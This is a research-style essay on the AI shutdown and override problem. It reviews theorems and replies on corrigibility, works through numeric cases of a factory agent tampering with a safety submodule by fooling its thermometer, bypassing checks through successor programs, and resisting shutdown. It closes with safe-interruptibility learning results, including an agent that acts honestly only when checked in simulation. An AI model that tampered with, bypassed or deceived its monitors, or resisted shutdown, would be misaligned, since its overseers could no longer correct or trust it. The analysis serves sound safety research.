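The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows why it is hard to build such an agent that is also useful. Imagine an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. Suppose its preferences are also *complete*, meaning that whenever it prefers neither of two prospects, it values them exactly equally. If it values a short run with three facts exactly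 as much as a long run with three, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each short run can therefore be equal in value to at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a blog post, describes the same difficulty in terms of what an agent would spend resources on. The designers want the agent to spend resources on turning a mediocre working day into a good one, but not on swapping either kind of day for a shutdown, or the reverse. If it valued a shutdown exactly as much as each kind of day, it would have to value the two days equally, and then it wouldn't work for the better one. An agent that maximizes a single number therefore cannot behave as the designers want in all these cases.

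Manipulating a real button takes time and effort that the agent could use for its job. Thornley's third theorem shows that this may not deter a patient agent, one that will accept less now in return for more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether a shutdown comes immediately or after one more step in which it discovers nothing. Then it will give up all 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second, so that it can discover the 101.

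The discount factor $\gamma$ from the reinforcement-learning formula is one measure of patience. An agent that values a fact learned one step later at $\gamma$ times its present value will make this trade if $101\gamma > 50$, which is true for any $\gamma$ above about 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would sacrifice up to 99 facts. A factory agent needs patience to maintain its machines or order materials in advance, but the same patience makes it willing to give up more to keep control of the plant. Designers could make the agent less patient, but it would do its job less well.

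Designers could also train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, so that the third assumption of the first theorem no longer holds. Thornley considers this at most part of a solution. An agent punished in training for blocking the button, for example, might learn to avoid only that, and could still build a decoy button, threaten the operators or get another agent to interfere. The aversion might also last throughout training but be too weak to stop the agent when it finds an unusually large opportunity. Nobody can currently inspect a trained system well enough to rule out either failure.

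The theorems narrow the search for a solution, because an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their assumptions. Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the use of the first theorem in arguments that AI could cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but does not dispute its proof. A common objection to those arguments is that people could switch a dangerous system off, and a common answer is that the stop-button problem is hard. Thorstad replies that this answer needs a more specific premise, namely that it is hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe, and that doesn't try to prevent such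 requests. Thorstad drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, because causing it might be welcome in those circumstances.

The reply begins with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog has an *unconditional* preference for eating the thing and a *conditional* preference for dropping it if its owner tells it to. In Thorstad's view, Thornley's theorem describes the unconditional preferences of an agent that nobody has asked to stop. An argument about catastrophe has to show what the agent would do after being asked to stop.

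Thorstad therefore adds a step at the start of Thornley's model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, so the agent may come to expect a worse outcome from continuing than from stopping. An agent that cares about human preferences will also distinguish between leaving the button alone and interfering with it against someone's express wishes, which violates the assumption that the agent doesn't care about manipulating the button in itself.

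Thornley argues that it may be hard to build an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad thinks this is far from showing that an agent would care so little about people that it would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe. He compares the agent to a dog that doesn't always do what its owner wants but, in his words, "will not eat me".

### How far the reply succeeds

Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't establish the danger of catastrophe. It links an agent's preferences to its treatment of the button, but it doesn't show which preferences the agent would have after a serious warning. A request could change the agent's beliefs a lot. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent if all goes well and −1,000 if there is a disaster, while shutting down is worth 5. The agent prefers to shut down once it thinks the probability of disaster is above about 0.5%, and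 an urgent request could easily raise its estimate past that point.

The effect depends on the stakes and on which harms the agent's objective includes. If the supervisor only wants to prevent a spoiled batch, which would reduce the value of continuing from 10 to 0, the agent prefers to shut down only if it thinks the batch is more likely than not to spoil. If its objective doesn't include the harm, the warning gives it no reason to stop. The reply is therefore weaker for ordinary accidents, which factory stop buttons mostly exist to prevent.

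A bigger weakness is that an agent with a conditional preference for obeying still has a reason to avoid being given the order. The agent in the 2015 model already has such a preference, since it always shuts down after a press. Yet when shutdown is worth 5, it scores 8.6 if it prevents the press and 7.5 if it doesn't. Similarly, a dog that always drops things on command may learn to eat them out of its owner's sight. Thorstad's own version of the problem requires that the agent not try to prevent requests, but the enlarged model starts with the request, so it leaves out anything the agent may have done beforehand to prevent one.

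The reply can answer this if the agent wants the information a request would give it. Thorstad appeals to work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including the Off-Switch Game, a model in which a robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. If the person knows their own preferences and acts on them, the robot does at least as well by letting the person decide, so it has no reason to hide from its supervisor.

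This result holds only under demanding conditions. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives the example of a robot assistant that is 90% sure its owner would like an expensive hotel. Booking the hotel immediately has an expected value of 40 and asking first has 40.5, so the robot asks. But the robot may mishear the answer. If it mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, one time in fifty, asking and obeying the answer it hears is worth only about 39.7, so it does better to book without asking. Neth also points out that some decision rules, including ones that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, can lead an agent to avoid information altogether. According to *The Oversight Game*, Garber and colleagues show that even an agent that shares its overseer's goals may resist shutdown if it has information the overseer lacks.

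An older objection is that an agent can treat a request to shut down as evidence of what people want and still refuse. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains that the agent may prefer to avoid the shutdown, learn more about what people want by observing them, and then pursue that goal itself. This would be harmless if the agent were sure to end up with the right goal. If its way of learning about human wishes is flawed, more observation may only make it more confident in a mistake. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that aims to maximize people's internal satisfaction, which would willingly find out whether opiates or stimulants work better but would resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people.

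Thorstad's best answer to Thornley's worry about narrow aversions is that an agent that respects human preferences might leave the button alone without any special training. But that respect has to cover subtle interference before anyone asks the agent to stop, and it has to outweigh whatever the agent would gain by continuing. Designers want a stop button partly because they may have failed to give the agent the right preferences. The agent's respect for their wishes may survive many such failures, but if they rely on it to protect the button, some of the failures that make the button necessary will also make the button less reliable.

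## Whether the same argument applies to an automatic override

The stop-button theorems are about a person who can end the agent's work, not a rule that takes over for a while. To see whether the agent would still have a reason to resist, it helps to write the argument out for an automatic override:

1. The primary agent ranks its actions by expected value.
2. Overrides lower that value.
3. The agent can foresee overrides and influence how often they happen.
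4. Some form of tampering costs less than it gains.

If all four premises are true, the agent has a reason to tamper with the submodule, though it might not act on that reason or might fail if it tried. The gain in the last premise has to be measured against the agent's best option that leaves the submodule alone.

### One shift in numbers

Suppose the agent can run a shift in a risky way, with hot ovens and a fast belt, or in a safe way. A risky shift is worth 100 units if nothing interrupts it and 30 if the submodule takes over, which happens 40% of the time. Its expected value is $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 30 = 72$. A safe shift never comes near the limits and is worth 80. The agent can also run the risky shift and blow cool air onto the thermometer. This lowers the shift's value by 5 units and cuts the chance of an override to 5%, for an expected value of $0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times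 30 - 5 = 91.5$.

| Course of action | Chance of an override | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Risky running | 40% | 72 |
| Safe running | 0% | 80 |
| Risky running with tampering | 5% | 91.5 |

With no submodule in the plant, the agent would run every shift the risky way and get 100. A submodule it cannot tamper with makes it run safely, without ever taking control. With the fan available, the agent tampers. Before subtracting the reward lost by tampering, the risky shift with the fan is worth 96.5, which is 16.5 more than the safe shift. With the same submodule, the agent therefore runs safely if tampering is impossible or would lose it more than 16.5, and tampers if the loss would be smaller.

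In general, let $V$ be the value of an uninterrupted risky shift, $L$ the loss from an override, $S$ the value of a safe shift, and $p'$ the chance of an override that remains after tampering. If safe running beats plain risky running, the agent gains by tampering at any cost $k$ such that

$$k < V - p'L - S.$$

The original 40% doesn't appear in this formula. If the submodule caught every risky shift, plain risky running would be worth only 30, but the agent would still give up as much as 16.5 to cut the chance of an override to 5%. Harsher overrides would hardly help either, since making an overridden shift worthless would lower the threshold only to 15. The designers would achieve more by making tampering less effective or safe running more productive. If the fan could cut the chance of an override only to 20%, the threshold would be 6. If instead a safe shift were worth 95, the threshold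 would be 1.5.

### An agent with several goals

Few real systems fit the first premise exactly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls it a substantive assumption. The premise concerns how an agent pursues its goals, whatever they are. Some people defend it by arguing that agents that violate it accept combinations of choices that are sure to lose, so training weeds them out. Tarsney is sceptical of that defence. How closely a trained agent fits the premise also depends on its learning algorithm.

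Even an agent that fits the argument's description perfectly may care about more than output. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. He gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many things. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A factory agent might similarly value the workers' safety, or the engineers' wish that nobody interfere with the thermometer.

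The best reply is that expected value can include all of this. If the agent dislikes tampering, that dislike lowers the expected value of tampering. Tampering beats safe running by 11.5 units, so the agent complies only if its aversion is worth more than that per shift. The objection then depends on how much weight the agent gives its other goals.

The factory is a harder case for Thorstad than the one he discusses. He argues against the claim that AI agents would disempower humanity, which would take an agent with almost no concern for people. Aiming a fan at a thermometer takes much less disregard for them. Thorstad admits to bending his own scruples from time to time, and one F-16 pilot expected that a single false alarm would lead his colleagues to switch off a system designed to save their lives. An agent with mostly decent goals could still have a reason for petty tampering. But Thorstad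 is right that this reason doesn't follow from the production objective alone, so anyone who says that a particular agent has it needs to say what else the agent values, and how much.

### Instrumental convergence and its critics

When nobody knows an agent's goals, the usual argument for expecting it to resist is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives this as the main reason to expect AI agents to develop a self-preservation goal. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

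Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved theorems that support the thesis by counting goals. In a simple version, shutdown leads to one final state, while continuing lets the agent choose among nine others. If an assignment of values makes shutdown the best of the ten, swapping its value with that of another state produces an equally simple assignment that favours continuing. If all such assignments are equally likely, shutdown is best only one time in ten.

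Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár apply similar reasoning to trained agents. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to optimal behaviour in training. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible because it implies that training has no bearing on behaviour in new situations. An agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely to steal an unattended albino snake as to walk away from it.

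Even if that assumption is true, the counting argument applies poorly to an override. Shutdown permanently prevents the agent from reaching any of the states it could have reached by continuing. After an override, the agent regains control of the plant and can still reach most of the same states a little later. An agent whose only goal was for the factory to end up in a certain condition would lose very little. The production agent loses more because its objective includes the output of every shift.

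In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions the thesis more broadly. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices would be rational for it. If two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Gallow does find some overall biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later, but none towards survival or acquiring resources. He answers the complaint that his models contain no acts like those on the usual list by saying that he wanted to prove things about every model, not any particular one.

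An agent biased towards having more choices later has some reason to avoid overrides, since it makes no choices while the backup controller runs the plant. But a bias towards leaving less to chance may lead an agent to run the plant safely rather than tamper with the override.

Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He concludes that power is useful for most possible goals, but that we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. In those cases, the thesis is little help in predicting what the agent will do. It is more help when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which cooling a thermometer would not give it.

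The factory argument doesn't need most of this because the engineers know roughly what the objective is. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, answers Gallow similarly, treating human override as an expected loss: the probability of an intervention multiplied by the loss it would cause. A goal that takes time to achieve faces this expected loss whatever proportion of other goals would favour survival. Knowing the objective also answers a question raised in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* about what it means to promote a goal in these arguments. In the factory, it means raising expected output.

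Clark concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. The factory numbers determine its size, but only for an invented shift. If training had given the agent some other objective, the engineers wouldn't know which numbers to use and would have to rely on the weaker general arguments.

### When an override is a loss

An override reduces the value of a risky shift from 100 to 30 only if the shift would otherwise have gone well. Suppose that whenever the submodule takes over, the shift would otherwise have had a probability $f$ of an oven fire, which would have left it worth −200 after repairs. Without the override, the shift would have been worth $100 - 300f$ on average, which is less than 30 if $f$ is above about 23%. The agent is then better off with the submodule and would have a reason to repair a broken thermometer.

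Clark states that an agent has reason to treat overrides purely as losses only if it expects neither to learn from them nor to have its mistakes caught. Being certain of its goal isn't enough, because an agent that is sure it should maximize output may also know that it sometimes misjudges the ovens.

This helps only with accidents that affect the objective, such as a fire. It may not help with fumes that slowly damage a worker's lungs. The agent also has less reason to value the submodule's corrections if it becomes better than the submodule at predicting fires.

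Thorstad's argument that a request to stop is evidence of danger applies only partly to an automatic override. A person who asks an agent to stop may know something the agent doesn't. If the override is a fixed rule based on the same thermometer the agent uses, its activation gives the agent no information it couldn't have calculated, unless the agent has misread the situation. An override from a submodule with its own sensors is more informative.

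The loss from an override can also be too small to make the agent either comply or tamper. If the agent lost 10 units per override instead of 70, risky running without tampering would be worth 96, risky running with tampering 94.5, and safe running 80. The agent would run the ovens hot and let the submodule intervene. The engineers would not have to worry about tampering, but they would be relying every day on a device they had meant to keep in reserve.

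### Whether the agent can see an override coming

Older machines don't satisfy the third premise. Perez notes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software designed to cheat on emissions tests, but the company's managers and engineers were responsible for it. A capable agent could work out for itself what stops it and how to prevent that.

The designers might try to hide the submodule from the agent. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* considers the same idea for a shutdown button, but notes that the best explanation of the agent's observations includes the button, because the button exists. Hiding a submodule may be harder still, because it acts so often. If the agent orders 90% heat and the heater sometimes drops to zero, the agent can't predict the heater's output without predicting when the drops will happen. A fixed temperature limit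 explains the pattern well and is easy to learn.

The agent also needs a way to influence overrides other than by behaving safely. If it controls only a heater and a belt, and the thermometer is sealed and accurate, it may have none, in which case the argument fails. A ventilation fan or an email account could give it one. An agent can sometimes find such a way without foresight, as the robot arm did when it learned by trial and error to leave a crate in front of a camera.

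### What tampering costs

An agent could be better off without overrides and still have no reason to tamper with them, because a benefit isn't always worth pursuing. Gallow says, for example, that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he would probably fail and he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

Clark includes the cost of failure when comparing ways of dealing with human overseers. An agent can accept their interventions, make itself indispensable, influence them, or remove their power. In slightly simplified notation, the net gain from an attempt, compared with accepting the interventions, is

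$$R = q\Delta - k - rD,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the attempt works, $\Delta$ is what the agent then gains, $k$ is the cost of trying, $r$ is the chance of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, and $D$ is the extra loss if it does. In the factory, the agent must also compare the result with safe running, which may be better than accepting the overrides.

Suppose there is a probability $r$ that the engineers discover the fan trick and stop the line, making the shift worthless. Tampering then beats safe running only if

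$$(1-r) \times 96.5 - 5 > 80,$$

which means that $r$ has to be below about 12%. If the engineers also take the agent off the plant for the next nine shifts, each worth 80, it has to be below about 1.4%. Even fairly poor monitoring can deter an agent if discovery costs it enough future work.

Tampering that lasts has the opposite effect. A crate left in front of a camera may stay there for months. If one act of tampering lasted 100 shifts undiscovered, an agent that valued later output as much as present output would sacrifice up to 1,650 units for it. The monitoring therefore has to catch tampering that has already been working for weeks, as well as new attempts.

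Clark points out that severe punishment does little to deter an agent that is confident of success, and that making success less likely works better. Clark also compares AI agents to employees and companies, which make similar calculations about the people and institutions that control them. Employees and companies almost never try to remove those in control, but they often make themselves hard to replace, lobby, or withhold information. By the same reasoning, a factory agent may have little reason to smash a thermometer and more reason to send the engineers reports that make the temperature limit look unnecessarily strict.

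### How an override differs from a button

| | Stop button | Automatic override |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person's decision | A fixed rule |
| Result | The agent's work stops, perhaps for good | The backup controller runs the plant for a while |
| What the agent would have to influence | People | Sensors, software, or the people who maintain them |
| Effect of good behaviour | A press becomes less likely | Overrides can almost disappear |

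An automatic rule can be more dependable than a person. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which applies the Simplex design to a neural network, the switch to the backup controller is automatic, so nobody has to notice the danger. Perez describes an accident in which stopping the machine depended on people. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

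But a rule only responds to what its designers anticipated. Conitzer notes this problem with *tripwires*, which monitor an AI for dangerous thoughts or actions. The designers may not know what to look for, especially if the AI tries to avoid detection. If the thermometer showed a normal temperature, a worker who smelled burning might still press the stop button, while a rule that reads only the thermometer would do nothing.

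Because an override is temporary, Russell's robot can still deliver the coffee, only later. The agent would lose 8,000 units from a permanent shutdown before 100 safe shifts, but only 70 from one override, so it would give up much more to prevent the shutdown. But overrides recur. Over 100 risky shifts, the agent would lose an average of 2,800 units to them, enough to justify considerable effort to prevent them.

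An override also leaves the agent's objective unchanged, so the factory argument doesn't depend on the claim that rational agents protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that claim. In practice, though, an override may lead to later changes in the agent. *Neural Simplex Architecture* retrains its neural controller while the plant is running, and engineers who see too many overrides in a log may replace the agent. If overrides do have such effects, avoiding them also protects the agent from the kind of correction that the stop button represents.

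A sensor that has been fooled once can probably be fooled again, whereas people may become suspicious. To help identify manipulation of human overseers, Clark proposes checking whether the agent would do just as well if the overseers saw its conduct accurately. The same test helps with sensors. If the thermometer always showed the true temperature, keeping the oven cool would still prevent overrides, so it counts as compliance, but the fan would be useless, so using it counts as tampering.

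The biggest difference is that the agent can avoid automatic overrides by behaving well. People may stop an AI for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, and Clark lists legal liability, caution, competition and political pressure. With a fixed temperature limit, the agent can act in a way that never triggers an override. If it could only run riskily, with or without tampering, it would give up as many as 24.5 units to tamper. Because it can also run safely, it would give up at most 16.5.

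The agent in Thornley's first theorem can't make a button press less likely by doing its job more safely. The case for resisting an override is therefore weaker than the case for resisting a button, as long as the AI can prevent overrides by running safely and still be productive. False alarms reduce this difference because they make running safely less valuable.

### Whether the submodule is part of the agent

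The AI may have a reason to interfere with the submodule that checks its commands, even though the two together can be described as a controller that maximizes output within safety limits. Someone might object that they form a single system, and that a system has no reason to resist itself. But the description is accurate as long as the submodule works, and it doesn't rule out one part having a reason to interfere with the other.

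Whether the agent and the submodule conflict depends on how the agent ranks its actions, not on where the code runs, so they could conflict even if they share a chip. If an override affects the ranking only by reducing output, as a jammed belt would, the agent may have a reason to prevent it. An agent that already ranks exceeding a limit as worse than any gain in output would not conflict with the submodule.

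Under action masking, the agent can choose only permitted commands, so there is nothing to override. It could still gain by tampering with the thermometer, because the list of permitted commands depends on the reading. In the earlier example, an oven at 236 °C with a limit of 250 °C could safely take a heater setting of up to 70%. If a fan made the thermometer read 221 °C, the submodule would permit 100%, and the oven would reach 256 °C with nothing recorded in the override log.

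Soares and colleagues object to adding a part meant to fight another part. Arbital develops this into a rule that designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to outwit them, even if they expect the search to fail. It accepts restraints as a fallback that designers don't plan to need, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky adds that designers should ask how to keep each safety measure from setting the agent against them.

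*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer designed to counteract the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. The factory's submodule only checks commands and leaves that incentive in place.

Plant engineers have a good reason to keep the safety submodule separate from the agent. If the agent learned its safety limits in the same training that taught it to run the plant, one training error could corrupt both. An independent submodule avoids this, but its independence also allows the agent's objective to conflict with it. The designers may want both an agent that accepts the limits and a separate submodule in case it doesn't.

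### Agents that rewrite themselves or build successors

An agent may be able to bypass the submodule without altering it. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) describes five levels of AI control, ranging from a system that follows a fixed control law to one that designs new control architectures and objectives while it is running. An agent at the highest level could write a faster program for the belt that sends commands straight to the motors, so the submodule would never receive them.

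Clark calls this *bypass*, meaning that the agent reorganizes its work so it no longer depends on anything its overseers control. In the factory, a complete bypass would make a risky shift worth 100, so the agent would give up as much as 20 units per shift to have one. It might also build one without considering the submodule, because the direct route is faster.

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. The agent could design the machines to halt safely on command, but this takes time and computing power, so it may leave the feature out unless its objective gives it a reason to include it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore includes successors in its formal definition of corrigibility. Every agent that the first one creates must obey the same shutdown conditions, as must every agent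 that those agents create.

Making the original agent obedient may not be enough. Arbital gives the example of an agent that willingly shuts down but first creates another agent to fetch the coffee. A factory agent could accept every override while a separate program it had written kept feeding trays into the oven. *Human Control* (2023) notes that only some proposed designs give an agent a reason to avoid building such helpers.

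An agent whose aversion to tampering with the submodule is strong enough to make it comply might still modify itself to remove that aversion and increase its output. If it objects to any tampering, including by its future self, it has a reason to keep the aversion, because deleting it would lead to more tampering. If it objects only to tampering in the present step, it may have no such reason. The designers would need to make the aversion cover tampering by the agent's future versions and by anything it builds.

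### A submodule with goals of its own

The argument so far assumes that the submodule follows a fixed rule. Engineers might instead use a second AI to judge the primary agent's commands. If this AI also ranks its actions by expected value, it may have its own reasons to manipulate the plant or resist the engineers.

If the submodule loses a point for every accident and nothing for lost production, it does best by keeping the plant stopped, and it has a reason to prevent the engineers from making it less strict. If it instead earns a point for every justified override, it has a reason to encourage the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. For example, it might expect 40 points if the primary agent runs 100 risky shifts and none if it runs 100 safe ones. If the engineers gave the submodule a share of the production reward to discourage false alarms, both AIs might gain when it ignored a breach.

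*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) recommends a verifier that predicts the consequences of actions and has no goals of its own. It might, for example, block any action with more than a 1% chance of irreversible harm. Such a verifier gains nothing from accidents, overrides or production, so the primary agent has nothing to offer it. The agent may still mislead it, because the verifier's predictions depend on the data it receives.

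## What agents learn when their actions are overruled

An agent that learns by trial and error may never learn to tamper with the safety submodule, even if it has a reason to. This depends largely on how its learning algorithm treats overrides. Some algorithms treat them as part of how the factory works, so the agent can plan around them. Others leave them out, so the agent learns to run the factory as though the submodule did not exist.

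### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong, who gave the example of the warehouse robot in the rain, wanted an agent to learn its job as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent, which they call *safely interruptible*, learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to cause them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog post *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented the idea as a new angle on corrigibility. Soares and colleagues had looked for an objective that would make an agent accept correction, whereas Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already right for the job and study the learning algorithm. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up about several agents learning at once, notes that installing a kill switch is technically easy but that it is hard to train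 an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

In their framework, a function $I(s)$ equals 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 in all others. A substitute policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ takes over during the interruption, as the backup controller does in the factory. The number $\theta$ is the probability that an interruption goes ahead when the state calls for one. The machines then receive action $a$ with probability

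$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

One approach treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. When a safety submodule slows the belt, the data that the algorithm learns from records the action as if the agent had chosen it. Some algorithms can learn the best policy from actions that differ from those the policy prescribes, and they handle an interruption as one more such action.

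### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic reinforcement-learning algorithms that differ in this respect. Both keep a table whose entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far it moves.

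Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right].$$

Sarsa values it by the action that actually comes next:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

The name Sarsa lists what the rule uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

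An example adapted from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs shows the effect. A production line can run cool or hot. A cool step earns 0.9 and never triggers an override. A hot step earns 1, but once the line is hot, the submodule stops it half the time. A stopped step earns nothing and leaves the line cool. With a discount factor of 0.5, running hot forever without overrides would be worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$, and running cool forever is worth 1.8.

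Suppose the agent takes a hot step and the submodule then stops the line. In the table, another hot step is currently worth 2 and a stop is worth 1. Q-learning uses the higher value and credits the first hot step with $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. Sarsa uses the value of the stop, because that is what happened, and credits the first hot step with $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. Over many steps, Sarsa's estimate for starting a hot run settles at about 1.63, which is less than 1.8, so the Sarsa agent learns to run cool. The Q-learning agent keeps ordering hot runs despite the stops.

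Unlike the Q-learning agent, the Sarsa agent has learned to comply, but its compliance depends on being unable to prevent overrides. Both agents could be given a fan that distorts the thermometer's reading and so prevents every override, but reduces the reward by 0.05 per step. Running hot with the fan is worth $0.95/(1-0.5) = 1.9$. This is more than running cool is worth to the Sarsa agent, so it learns to tamper. The Q-learning agent doesn't learn to use the fan, because its estimates are already calculated as if nothing will stop the line. Leaving overrides out of the learning therefore removes both the incentive to tamper and the incentive to comply.

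Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that Sarsa is not. Their one-line fix, *Safe Sarsa*, replaces the action that actually came next with one drawn from the agent's own policy, which is what the agent would have done if nobody had interrupted it.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state again and again, and constant interruptions could prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta$ start below 1 and approach 1 slowly as the agent learns. In a real plant, that would mean letting some dangerous commands through during training. If the submodule always blocked a command, the agent would never learn what the command does, and its entry in the table would keep its initial value. Training in a simulator avoids the problem to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

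Q-learning disregards overrides only if the training data record the action that the machines carried out. If the data instead pair the agent's own command with the reward that followed the override, ordering a hot run will often appear to earn nothing, and even a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid overrides by any means it can find. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can use the choice of which action to record deliberately.

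An agent should plan ahead for some stops. If engineers halt the line at two o'clock every night, the agent should empty the ovens before then. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

They also challenge the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down because a shutdown lowers its expected reward. Their counterexample is an idealized agent with a list of every deterministic world a computer could simulate. It acts as would be best in the first world on the list that fits its experience, and occasionally explores. With two small modifications, its average shortfall from the best uninterrupted behaviour shrinks to zero however often people interrupt it. No computer could run this agent, but it shows that intelligence alone doesn't produce resistance.

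Whether an agent is safely interruptible still depends on what it maximizes. The same work proves that a policy chosen to earn the most reward, taking the interruptions into account, is not safely interruptible in general. A factory agent that has a good model of the submodule and calculates its best course of action would follow such a policy. The argument from expected value therefore still holds, but the work shows how to build an agent to which it doesn't apply.

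### A model in which the plant does something else

In the factory, whether a submodule overrides the agent depends on the agent's command as well as on the state of the plant. Langlois and Everitt's model covers this case and many others. It adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to a *Markov decision process*, the standard description of a learning problem by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The function gives the probability that action $a$ is carried out when the agent has policy $\pi$ in state $s$. With no submodule, this probability is $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also represent an overseer who inspects the agent's program, or runs it in simulation, before letting it act.

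In this model, an agent has an *adversarial state incentive* if it steers the plant towards states with fewer overrides. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it adjusts its current command or its policy to avoid an override. Despite their names, either incentive can lead the agent to comply.

Langlois and Everitt derive the agent's incentives from a causal diagram in which both the override rule and the agent's policy affect the reward. The agent has an incentive to respond to the rule only if its policy can change something through which the rule affects the reward, such as the action carried out now or a state the plant reaches later. Each learning objective implies a different diagram, and some diagrams lack this connection, so those objectives give the agent no incentive to respond to the rule.

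| Objective | Example | What it assumes about actions | Steers towards states with fewer overrides | Shapes the policy to escape an override now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Nothing; it counts the total reward received | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The plant carries out the best action | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | The plant carries out the policy's own choice | No | No |
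| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Overrides affect later actions but not the present one | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and keep those that score well. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe Sarsa, while Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. In effect, an Empirical Sarsa agent accounts for overrides of its future actions but not of its current one.

These results show that whether an algorithm leaves overrides out of what it learns depends on which next action its update uses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had attributed the difference to whether the algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, or *on-policy*, meaning that it learns about the policy it follows. That explanation fits Q-learning, which is off-policy, and Sarsa, which is on-policy, but not Virtual Sarsa, which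 is on-policy and still leaves overrides out, as Q-learning does.

### The simulated overseer

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on a small task with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In simulation, completing the job honestly earns a reward of 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent receives −3.

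Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 independent runs. The last column gives the average reward per episode implied by the design, ignoring discounting.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
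| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

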